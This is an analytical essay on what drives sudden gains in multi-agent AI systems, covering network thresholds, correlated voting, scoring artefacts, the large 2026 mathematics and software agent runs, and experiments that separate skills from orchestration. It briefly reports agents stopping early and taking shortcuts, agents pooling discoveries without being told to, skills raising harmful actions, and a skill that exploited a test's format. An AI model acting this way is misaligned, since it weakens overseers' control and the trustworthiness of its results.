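An agent that can't do a task can hand it on only if some route leads to an agent that can. In a network of N agents where each pair has the same small chance p of a useful link, each agent has about c = pN links. Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* explains a result of the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi, who showed that the structure of such a network changes at exactly c = 1. When c is below 1, the agents form many small, separate groups, and when it is above 1, one large group contains a share S of all the agents that does not shrink as the network grows.

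*Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) gives a short derivation of S. Take any agent and ask how it could be outside the large group. With respect to each other agent, there are two possibilities. Either the two have no link, which has probability 1 − p, or they have a link but the other agent is outside the group too, which has probability p(1 − S). These add up to 1 − pS. One or the other must hold for all N − 1 other agents, so

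1 − S = (1 − pS)^(N−1)

and in a large network this becomes

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) plots both sides against S to show when there is another solution. The right side starts with slope c and then flattens, so it can meet the line S a second time only if c is greater than 1. The large group contains about 18% of the agents at c = 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. Among 10,000 agents, the largest group would have at most a few dozen members if agents averaged half a link each, and about 8,000 if they averaged two.

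The curve bends sharply here but does not jump, since S starts from zero and at first grows by about two percentage points for every additional 0.01 links per agent. The useful effect may start even more slowly. If a request arrives at a random agent and needs one particular specialist, both must belong to the large group. The probability of that is S², which is only 3% at c = 1.1 but 64% at c = 2.

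Newman points out that real networks, unlike random ones, contain many tight clusters and often a few hubs with a huge number of links. Hubs can remove the threshold. If every link goes to one central orchestrator, the connected share is c/2, and it grows in a straight line from the first link. *Are randomly grown graphs really random?* finds that a network that adds members over time needs only half as many links to form a large group as a fixed network with the same distribution of links. Newman also lists eleven real networks, including the Web, a power grid and film actors who have worked together, that average between 2.7 and 113 links per member, all far past the threshold. Networks of agents may likewise cross it early, before their members can do much for one another.

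A better test for agents comes from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*. Their agents look for a hidden answer, such as the settings that trigger a software fault. In each round, every surviving wrong hypothesis branches into b new ones. Each agent tests a hypothesis and tells d other agents the result, and each message lets the receiver discard a fraction q of its wrong hypotheses. From one round to the next, the number of wrong hypotheses is therefore multiplied by roughly

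b × (1 − q)^d

With b = 2 and q = 0.1, this factor is 1.06 for six contacts and 0.96 for seven. Adding one contact per agent therefore makes the search converge on the answer instead of growing steadily more muddled.

Groups of 40 simple rule-following programs behaved almost as the theory predicts. Language-model agents usually needed more contacts than predicted, especially when they could choose what to report. On an artificial puzzle, the predicted threshold was 6.1 contacts. Agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, needed 6.6 when software passed on every result automatically and 16 when they chose what to report, because they often failed to report negative results. The same group with ten contacts per agent would therefore be above the threshold with automatic reporting and below it when agents chose. When copies of GPT-6 Luna reasoned for longer, they concentrated on the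 same promising hypotheses and usually needed more contacts, although each agent was at least as likely as before to find the answer.

In Zheng and colleagues' theory, such thresholds don't arise when one result reveals nothing about the other possibilities, as with guesses at a password, and more contacts can't speed up a job whose steps must happen in order. Even where a threshold exists, success rises smoothly around it when the search has a limited number of rounds. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found that groups also shifted gradually between disorder and agreement when agents on a grid repeatedly chose yes or no after seeing their neighbours' choices. They did so mainly because the models already leaned towards one answer, not because neighbours influenced one another.

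### Voting

Majority voting can magnify a small change in each agent. Three agents reach the right majority if all three are right or if exactly two are. If each is right with probability p, the chance of this is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 65% when p is 60%. The same kind of count for 101 agents gives a much steeper curve.

| Each agent is right | The majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2% |
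| 45% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% |
| 60% | 98% |

A new model or a few good skills that raised each agent's accuracy from 45% to 55% would therefore raise the group's accuracy by 68 percentage points. Introducing voting could by itself cause a jump, upwards if the agents are usually right and downwards if they are usually wrong.

This is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions, including two possible answers, equally accurate voters and, most importantly, independence, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

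Copies of one model are not independent. They learned from the same data, so they share gaps and misconceptions and tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on 60 of 100 questions and 15% of the time on the other 40. Each copy averages 60%, as in the last row of the table. A vote among 101 copies will be right on nearly all of the 60 easier questions and wrong on nearly all of the rest, so the group also scores 60%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

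A standard formula converts correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between any two voting agents' errors is 0.3, then 101 agents are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

Measured correlations are often high. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model debate their answers. Measured by the variety of their final answers, 30 copies were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.8 independent ones. The debate caused part of this correlation, since on open-ended mathematics problems, copies that never saw one another's answers were equivalent to about six independent ones. Mixing models from different companies helped, but changing how the agents communicated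 did not.

Different models can still make the same mistakes. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted share prices. A majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models had voted independently, but it was right 59.9% of the time, and the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Share prices are an extreme case, because unexpected news makes every forecaster wrong at once. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with questions that have settled answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

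With only two or three effective voters, the steep curve in the table nearly disappears. Voting is therefore less likely to cause jumps than the theorem suggests, unless the agents make different mistakes or can test an answer instead of counting votes.

### Growth with team size

If thresholds like these were common, collectives might improve abruptly as they grow. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an early study, seemed to show this. It arranged GPT-3.5 agents in networks of 1 to 64 nodes. An agent at each node produced a piece of work and an agent on each link criticised it, so the densest network had more than a thousand agents. Average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A majority vote using the same number of model calls added only 0.9%.

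Qian and colleagues called this S-shaped curve a "collaborative scaling law". It was weak evidence for a law, since they fitted a curve with four adjustable numbers separately to each kind of network, and tested only seven sizes. The horizontal axis also matters, because each step along it doubled the number of nodes. Part of their explanation is that larger networks are more likely to raise a rare but useful point. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of raising it, the chance that it comes up at least once is

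1 − 0.999^n

after n exchanges. This has the same form as the smooth skill curve from the case for gradual growth. Plotted against doublings of n, however, it looks S-shaped. An S on such an axis needs no threshold.

Later studies have not confirmed a general law. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of one to eight agents that took turns discussing a question. Small models did no better in groups. With larger models, performance typically rose and then fell as agents were added. In one test on abstract algebra, accuracy was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight, but there were only 17 questions per subject, too few to locate the peak precisely. Kim and colleagues found no reliable effect of the number of agents in teams of up to four. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of five or fewer to predict the effective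 size of large teams. An S-shaped curve was off by at least 68% on average, and their own formula by 12% or less, though this tested how varied the answers were, not how accurate. Team size alone seems to predict little, and the kind of task and the accuracy of a single agent (as in the 45% threshold) probably matter more.

### Jumps created by scoring

A similar dispute about single models shows how a score can create a jump. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then it gets the whole answer right with probability of about

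p^L

This is the skills formula again. As p rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the score on five-token answers goes from 3% to 59%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic ability came from the way answers were scored. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. Adding test questions also revealed gradual improvement, because a small test can't reliably distinguish a low success rate from zero. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all of 20 questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

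Critics have since found jumps that remain when the score is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models during training on two broad knowledge tests. Performance began to improve at about the same point whether they measured accuracy or the probability the model assigned to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that training runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps can miss them. For example, four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not pass its cut-off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice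 of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about what it means to have mastered a task. Someone who needs a sum doesn't benefit from an answer with four correct digits out of five, and a financial report with one wrong revenue figure may be worse than none. For work like this, the all-or-nothing score measures usefulness, and a jump in it is a real jump in what people can do with the collective. Okawa and colleagues even call the smooth, additive score deceptive. But the additive score is much better for forecasting, since its partial credit shows progress while the all-or-nothing score is still close to zero. It makes sense to record both.

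### How an abrupt change can look smooth

It is just as easy to mistake sudden jumps for steady growth. In the earlier example, an orchestrator immediately raises a collective from 40% to 60% of its tasks, against a trend of one point a month. If every owner in a large network of such collectives installs it in the same month, the average gains 21 points, a jump equal to 20 months of the trend. If a tenth of the owners install it each month, each collective still improves overnight when its owner installs it, but the average gains only three points a month for ten months. The jump in the first month is then equal to only two months of the trend, and the rest looks like a steady, somewhat faster trend.

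Averaging over tasks has the same effect. If a benchmark has 50 kinds of task, and a collective goes from complete failure to complete success on one kind each month, its average score rises by two points a month, although no single ability improved gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a milder version, in which particular abilities appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. In its example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, though the models themselves had not changed.

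An average can hide a large change. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the central orchestrator improved performance in finance about as much as it reduced it in Minecraft, so the mean of the two scores would show almost no effect.

The shape of a curve therefore doesn't reveal its cause, even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a collective's score on ten-part tasks rises from 35% to 90% over a year. Its library may have grown from 90% to 99% of the necessary skills. Alternatively, a series of better checking rules, or a series of better models, may have cut the error rate on each part from 10% to 1%. If these improvements arrived at the same pace, all three histories would produce the same curve, because they follow the same formula. Telling them apart requires knowing what changed and when, or changing one thing while keeping the others fixed.

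## What the large agent runs of 2026 show

Kim and colleagues tested only small teams with small budgets. In 2026, AI companies ran teams of dozens, hundreds and finally about 10,000 agents on jobs that lasted days. The companies wanted results and were not running experiments, so they often changed the model, the number of agents and the orchestration at once. A few runs still contain good clues about which of these changes made the difference.

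### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time (a singularity). In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

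According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on September 1 that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. They had been training a new model since August 28, and it was already doing far better on their benchmarks than earlier models. They decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems.

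The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could message others in their group. The researchers also made the first division of the work by giving different groups different versions of a problem. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

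One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form even if no outside force acts on the fluid. The result surprised the researchers, who concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave those agents the Euler solution.

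The researchers also encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and put these into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts and had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. During the run, OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

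The agents produced the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. On Navier–Stokes alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Split equally among 10,000 agents, that would be 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. The agents seem to have worked mostly on their own and messaged each other only occasionally.

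OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That fits a calculation by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. He calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

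### Why nobody can say what caused the success

Between the Euler proof and the Navier–Stokes proof, the number of agents on the problem rose about a hundredfold. The Navier–Stokes agents also had a related problem that had already been solved to learn from, prompts that combined the insights of several groups and, for at least part of the time, a better model. OpenAI doesn't say when the agents switched models, so we can't compare their progress before and after the switch.

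There is a strong case for crediting the model with the result. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and cites the "step change" in its performance as a reason for starting the project. In a rival effort, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mostly using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI's agents needed about two days for the unforced version. The comparison is rough because the theorems are different and the two efforts differed in the number of agents as well as the model.

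Supporters of the skill pathway can point to what the agents started with. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians who had found a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had used this method to prove that a version of the Euler equations can break down, but their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the rules of the Millennium problem don't allow. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. The Euler solution that OpenAI put into the agents' prompts was also reusable know-how, and so a skill in the sense used here.

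The agents may also have benefited from the rival pair's work. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

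The orchestration was elaborate. Separate groups of agents explored on their own and later combined their results, much like the partially connected groups of people in Derex and Boyd's experiment, who found solutions that fully connected groups missed. But people did much of this orchestration. They chose which problem to pursue, moved the agents and decided when to merge the insights. If these decisions mattered, the run is weaker evidence of what a collective of agents can do without help.

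OpenAI reports no control run. It doesn't describe an attempt by a single agent with the same model, or by 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. The second of these would be especially informative, because a large number of separate attempts can succeed without any coordination. Suppose a single agent has a chance of only 1 in 10,000 of finding the proof. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is

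1 − 0.9999^10,000

or about 63%. Copies of one model are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. Someone would also have to pick out the correct proof, and this could be expensive if a Lean check takes 17 hours. Even so, a swarm could do something that a single agent almost never does, and the messages between its members might have contributed nothing.

### The October manuscripts

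Four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to a result. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

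The single agents in October probably ran on the same model as the swarm, or on a later version of it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to "an internal frontier model", and those words link to the Navier–Stokes announcement. The model was still in training in September, so the version used in October may have been better.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that an average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000. That is too few tokens for a huge team of agents. If the failed attempts used about as many, all 4,000 problems together took between 4 and 80 billion tokens, which is less than the swarm used on Navier–Stokes alone.

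According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and AI systems had ranked 90 of the problems with apparent proofs among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. A single agent achieved most of these results, with no one to divide the work and no specialists to consult. This is good evidence that the underlying model accounts for much of what OpenAI's agents can do in mathematics.

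One of the release's most important results complicates this because it did not come from the standard procedure. The result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line, at 1/2. The new theorem shows that none lie to the right of 7/8. Leech and colleagues take OpenAI's remark about the procedure to mean that this proof needed much more than the usual three hours of computation. It is unclear whether it also needed more agents. Plausibly, single agents can handle most of the problems and only the hardest require something larger, but one exceptional result can't establish that.

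The results also build on one another. Four other papers in the release cite the theorem about the zeta function. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. So even if each paper was the work of a single agent, some agents could apparently use what others had found. This is growth by accumulation, with theorems in place of skills, and it needed no orchestrator beyond whoever passed the results along.

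### How much a team spends

Anthropic ran a much smaller team in August. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They did not prove the hypothesis, which is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, but they proved that at least 67.2% do. The previous record was 41.6%.

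Sumner contributed little besides encouragement, such as "keep going", so Claude handled nearly all of the orchestration. Two of the subagents developed the key ideas, and 13 others contributed to them. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed. A further 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The published record of one subagent shows that it kept its reasoning in files of notes and drafts, received occasional messages from the session in charge, and had other subagents act as referees.

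The team succeeded where the first attempt had failed, but this doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration. The second attempt also had more time and came with encouragement, which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. The team may have succeeded because it went deeper, because it checked its work or because Claude was now willing to persist.

The number of agents turns out to be a poor guide to how much computation a run uses.

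| Run | Agents | Output tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on the zeta function, August | about 60 | 31 million | at most 500,000 |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, September | about 10,000 | 130 billion | about 13 million |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts, per result | usually 1 | roughly 1 to 20 million | roughly 1 to 20 million |

The whole Claude team, including the failed first attempt, wrote about one and a half times the upper estimate for a single agent in October. A huge budget therefore can't explain its result, and a single agent could have done a comparable amount of thinking. The Navier–Stokes swarm, by contrast, did have a huge budget. Each of its 10,000 members wrote about as much as one October agent, and the total budget was roughly that of at least 6,500 separate October attempts on the same problem.

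### The proofs of November

On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he said he had found "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). This was a partnership between an expert and a model, and Alpöge's description does not specify whether Claude was one agent or many.

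The proof's length suggests that many agents took part at some stage. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives it as 17 million lines of Lean, which is 170 million tokens at ten tokens a line. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 20 days to produce that, even without pausing to think or make corrections. Unless a script generated much of the code, a team of agents probably wrote it in parallel. That would be orchestration applied to the formal version, and it would be little evidence of who or what found the main idea.

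Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The result means that some polynomials with fairly simple definitions can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with finding the proof, writing the 70-page paper and producing about 73,000 lines of Lean. This description could fit either a single agent or a large team.

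In October, both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain computations must be. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. So more than one agent was involved, at least in the checking.

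The timing of these proofs is weak evidence for the model explanation. The two companies' papers on VP ≠ VNP appeared about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key points, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). If one company's clever orchestrator had been responsible, we would expect that company to be well ahead. Two companies are more likely to finish at about the same time if both depend on something improving at a similar rate everywhere, such as the underlying models or the amount of computation. However, a company that already has a proof may publish it as soon as a competitor does, so the discoveries could have been weeks apart.

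### Cursor's browser

The software projects of early 2026 show more about orchestration, because the developers described what went wrong before they found an arrangement that worked. In January, the coding company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. They worked for a week without human help and wrote more than a million lines of code. Michael Truell, the company's chief executive, said the browser "kind of works". It was buggy and incomplete, but Willison had not expected a browser written mostly by AI until 2029 (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

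Cursor's engineers had begun by giving all agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while it made changes. Agents held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed down to the speed of two or three. The engineers then removed the locks and let an agent's change fail if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents became cautious, making small, safe changes and leaving the difficult problems to others, so the work continued without progress.

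The arrangement that worked gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and worked only on that until it was finished. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor also tried a role for combining the workers' changes and resolving conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

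This is one of the clearest cases of the orchestration pathway in a large collective. If twenty agents were doing the work of two or three, removing that bottleneck could make the same team seven to ten times as fast, without new skills or a better model. The case also fits the idea that a collective can have much unused ability. But Cursor didn't publish scores for the failed arrangements, so the actual gain is unknown.

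The model mattered too. Cursor found that GPT-5.2 stayed on task longer than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, called the browser a direct result of progress in the company's models. Cursor credited both smarter models and its own software for coordinating hundreds of agents. Each company had an interest in its explanation, but both could be right, because an orchestrator that can run agents for a week is of little use if they lose track of the task after an hour.

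### Anthropic's C compiler

In February, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of roughly $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for three kinds of processor. It relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

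The team had no orchestrator. Each agent chose what to do next, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by writing a short file to a shared folder. Nearly the same arrangement had failed at Cursor. It may have worked here because the team was smaller, and because a compiler comes with large sets of tests that can fail independently. With hundreds of tests failing, each of the 16 agents could easily find a different problem to fix.

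That stopped when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this with a new testing program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to lie in that selection. Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files.

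Carlini's program counts as orchestration under the rule of classifying an addition by what it changes, because its main effect was to divide a single task into many. It could also be called a skill, since the agents used it as a tool. With the program, the stalled team began to make progress again, while the model and the agents' other abilities stayed the same. Of all the runs described here, this comes closest to a sudden gain with a known cause, although Carlini didn't measure its size.

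The same project provides some of the best evidence that the model matters. Carlini had used it as a test for earlier versions of Claude. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could. No testing program would have been enough with the first Opus 4 models. Opus 4.6 still needed the testing program, though, and 16 copies of it were stuck without it.

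In both software projects, people worked out how the agents should coordinate, but agents can also begin to do this themselves. In a July 2026 incident, agents that OpenAI was testing pooled their discoveries without being told to.

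## Experiments that separate skills from orchestration

None of the large runs of 2026 changed one thing at a time, so people can still argue about what caused their results. A laboratory can test skills and orchestration separately with a much smaller collective. The basic design keeps the underlying model fixed and combines each set of skills, old and new, with each orchestration, old and new. This gives four versions of the collective, which all attempt the same tasks.

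The researchers need to decide in advance which additions count as skills and which as orchestration. They also need to stop the agents from saving skills during the test, because any new skills would change the "old" library.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose the four versions complete these shares of the tasks:

| | Old orchestration | New orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Old skills | 20% | 25% |
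| New skills | 30% | 60% |

Together, the new skills and the new orchestration add 40 points. If the laboratory installs the skills first, they add 10 points and the orchestration then adds 30. If it installs the orchestration first, the orchestration adds only 5 points and the skills then add 35. So a developer would credit at least three-quarters of the gain to whichever change came second.

Separately, the changes are worth 10 + 5 = 15 points. The other 25 come from the combination, which statisticians call the interaction:

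interaction = both − skills alone − orchestration alone + neither = 60 − 30 − 25 + 20 = 25

This could happen if the new library were full of specialists that the old orchestrator rarely chose, while the new orchestrator chose well but had few specialists to choose from.

If the share of tasks completed is coverage × execution, as in the earlier formula, improvements multiply, which produces a small interaction without any such explanation. New skills alone raised the score by a factor of 1.5 and new orchestration alone by 1.25, so together they should bring it to 20% × 1.5 × 1.25 = 37.5%. Multiplication therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 25 points.

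The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. Skills get (10 + 35) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points and orchestration gets (30 + 5) ÷ 2 = 17.5, which add up to 40.

Testing every combination takes many more runs as parts are added, because n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested all 16 combinations for an agent with four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection). Each module ran on either a small model, Llama 3 8B, or the model being assessed. This shows which module benefits most from a different model, but it can't show the effect of orchestration, because the modules always worked together in the same way. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies the same averaging to the individual steps inside a skill.

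### What the averages hide

Shapley values don't show whether the gain from one change depends on the other. If the agents had scored 42.5% with only the new skills and 37.5% with only the new orchestration, the values would again be 22.5 and 17.5 points, but the two changes would not interact. Adding only the skills would then raise the score by 22.5 points, compared with 10 in the original example.

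Sometimes, by contrast, adding either skills or orchestration makes the other unnecessary. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on office work in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. Some agents received skills that explained each service's commands, and some received a "meta prompt" of ten rules for working across the services, such as processing every item, not only the first few. The meta prompt is the closest thing to orchestration in the experiment.

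Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the OpenClaw agent software, completed 0% of the tasks with neither the skills nor the meta prompt and 56% with both. The interaction was −60 points, so the two additions, each used alone, raised the completion rate by an average of 58 points. Shapley averaging would assign each about 28 points, although a developer could have removed either one with almost no loss in performance. Li, Choe and colleagues think the remaining tasks may have been too hard. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

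The credit also depends on the outcome. On separate safety tasks, skills made harmful actions more common and the meta prompt counteracted this.

Averaging over tasks can hide as much as averaging over orders. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports a test in which a skill raised a small model's score on 124 mathematics questions from about 35% to 56%. All of this gain came from 53 questions that contained a particular recurring answer option, on which the score rose from 11.2% to 71.5%. On the other 71 questions, it fell from 52.7% to 43.7%. The skill had probably taught the model something about the format of the test. (The researchers defined these groups after seeing the results, so this needs a fresh test.)

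### How well skills and software fit together

*SkillOpt* comes closer to the crossed design with a strong model. In *SkillOpt* (2026), one model repeatedly edits a skill document and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a set of practice tasks. The researchers tried the results with GPT-5.5 in direct chat and in two kinds of agent software (also called harnesses or scaffolds), Codex and Claude Code. These are the percentages of spreadsheet tasks completed:

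| Skill | Direct chat | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Expert-written | 72.9 | 50.7 | 37.1 |
| Optimised for that setting | 80.7 | 85.0 | 80.4 |

Codex scored 14 points below direct chat with no skill and 22 points below it with the expert-written skill, but four points above it with optimised skills. A laboratory that tested the software only without skills would have rejected the program that performed best with optimised skills.

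Only the first two rows form a proper crossed design, because the optimised skills differ from column to column. This makes the optimised skills' high scores hard to classify. Some of the improvement comes from better spreadsheet know-how, and some may come from instructions that suit one program's tools and habits. Moving the skills to a different program helps separate the two.

### Moving and removing skills

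A useful way to test a skill library is to move it to another orchestrator and measure the share of its benefit that remains. If the benefit remains, it probably comes from the skills themselves, and if it disappears, it depended on the original orchestrator.

In *SkillOpt*, a spreadsheet skill optimised in Codex raised Claude Code's score from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly more than a skill optimised in Claude Code did. When a spreadsheet skill was moved from Claude Code to Codex, about three-quarters of the gain remained. Mathematics skills transferred much less well. A skill from Codex improved Claude Code's score by 1.6 points, a tenth of the gain from a skill optimised for Claude Code, and about 30% of the gain remained when a skill was moved the other way. So the spreadsheet gains came mostly from know-how that works in both programs, while most of the mathematics gains depended on how well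 the skill fitted the software running it.

These tests moved skills between programs that run a single agent. Researchers should also move a skill library between orchestrators that direct the same team of agents. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated Claude Code using AgentFactory's saved sub-agents, but they did not compare this with Claude Code working without them, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the sub-agents helped.

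Skills can also be moved to a different model. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports 18 such moves among three models. In every case, the receiving model scored 3 to 50 points higher than it did with no skills, but higher still with a library trained for it. A laboratory that upgrades its model and keeps an old library may therefore underestimate how much skills can add to the new model.

Another control is to remove skills from the finished system one at a time. This can identify the useful ones, but the losses don't have to add up to the total gain. In the worked example, removing the new skills lowers performance by 35 points and removing the new orchestration lowers it by 30, so the losses total 65 points although the gain was 40. If two skills do the same job, removing either one alone has no effect and both look useless, so it's worth removing groups of similar skills as well.

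*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 software-engineering skills individually in four configurations of model and software. Overall, four clearly helped and two clearly did harm. Each skill had only ten tasks, and 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about five false alarms by chance, so the result is weak evidence about the other 92. It does suggest that a typical skill has little or no effect on these tasks.

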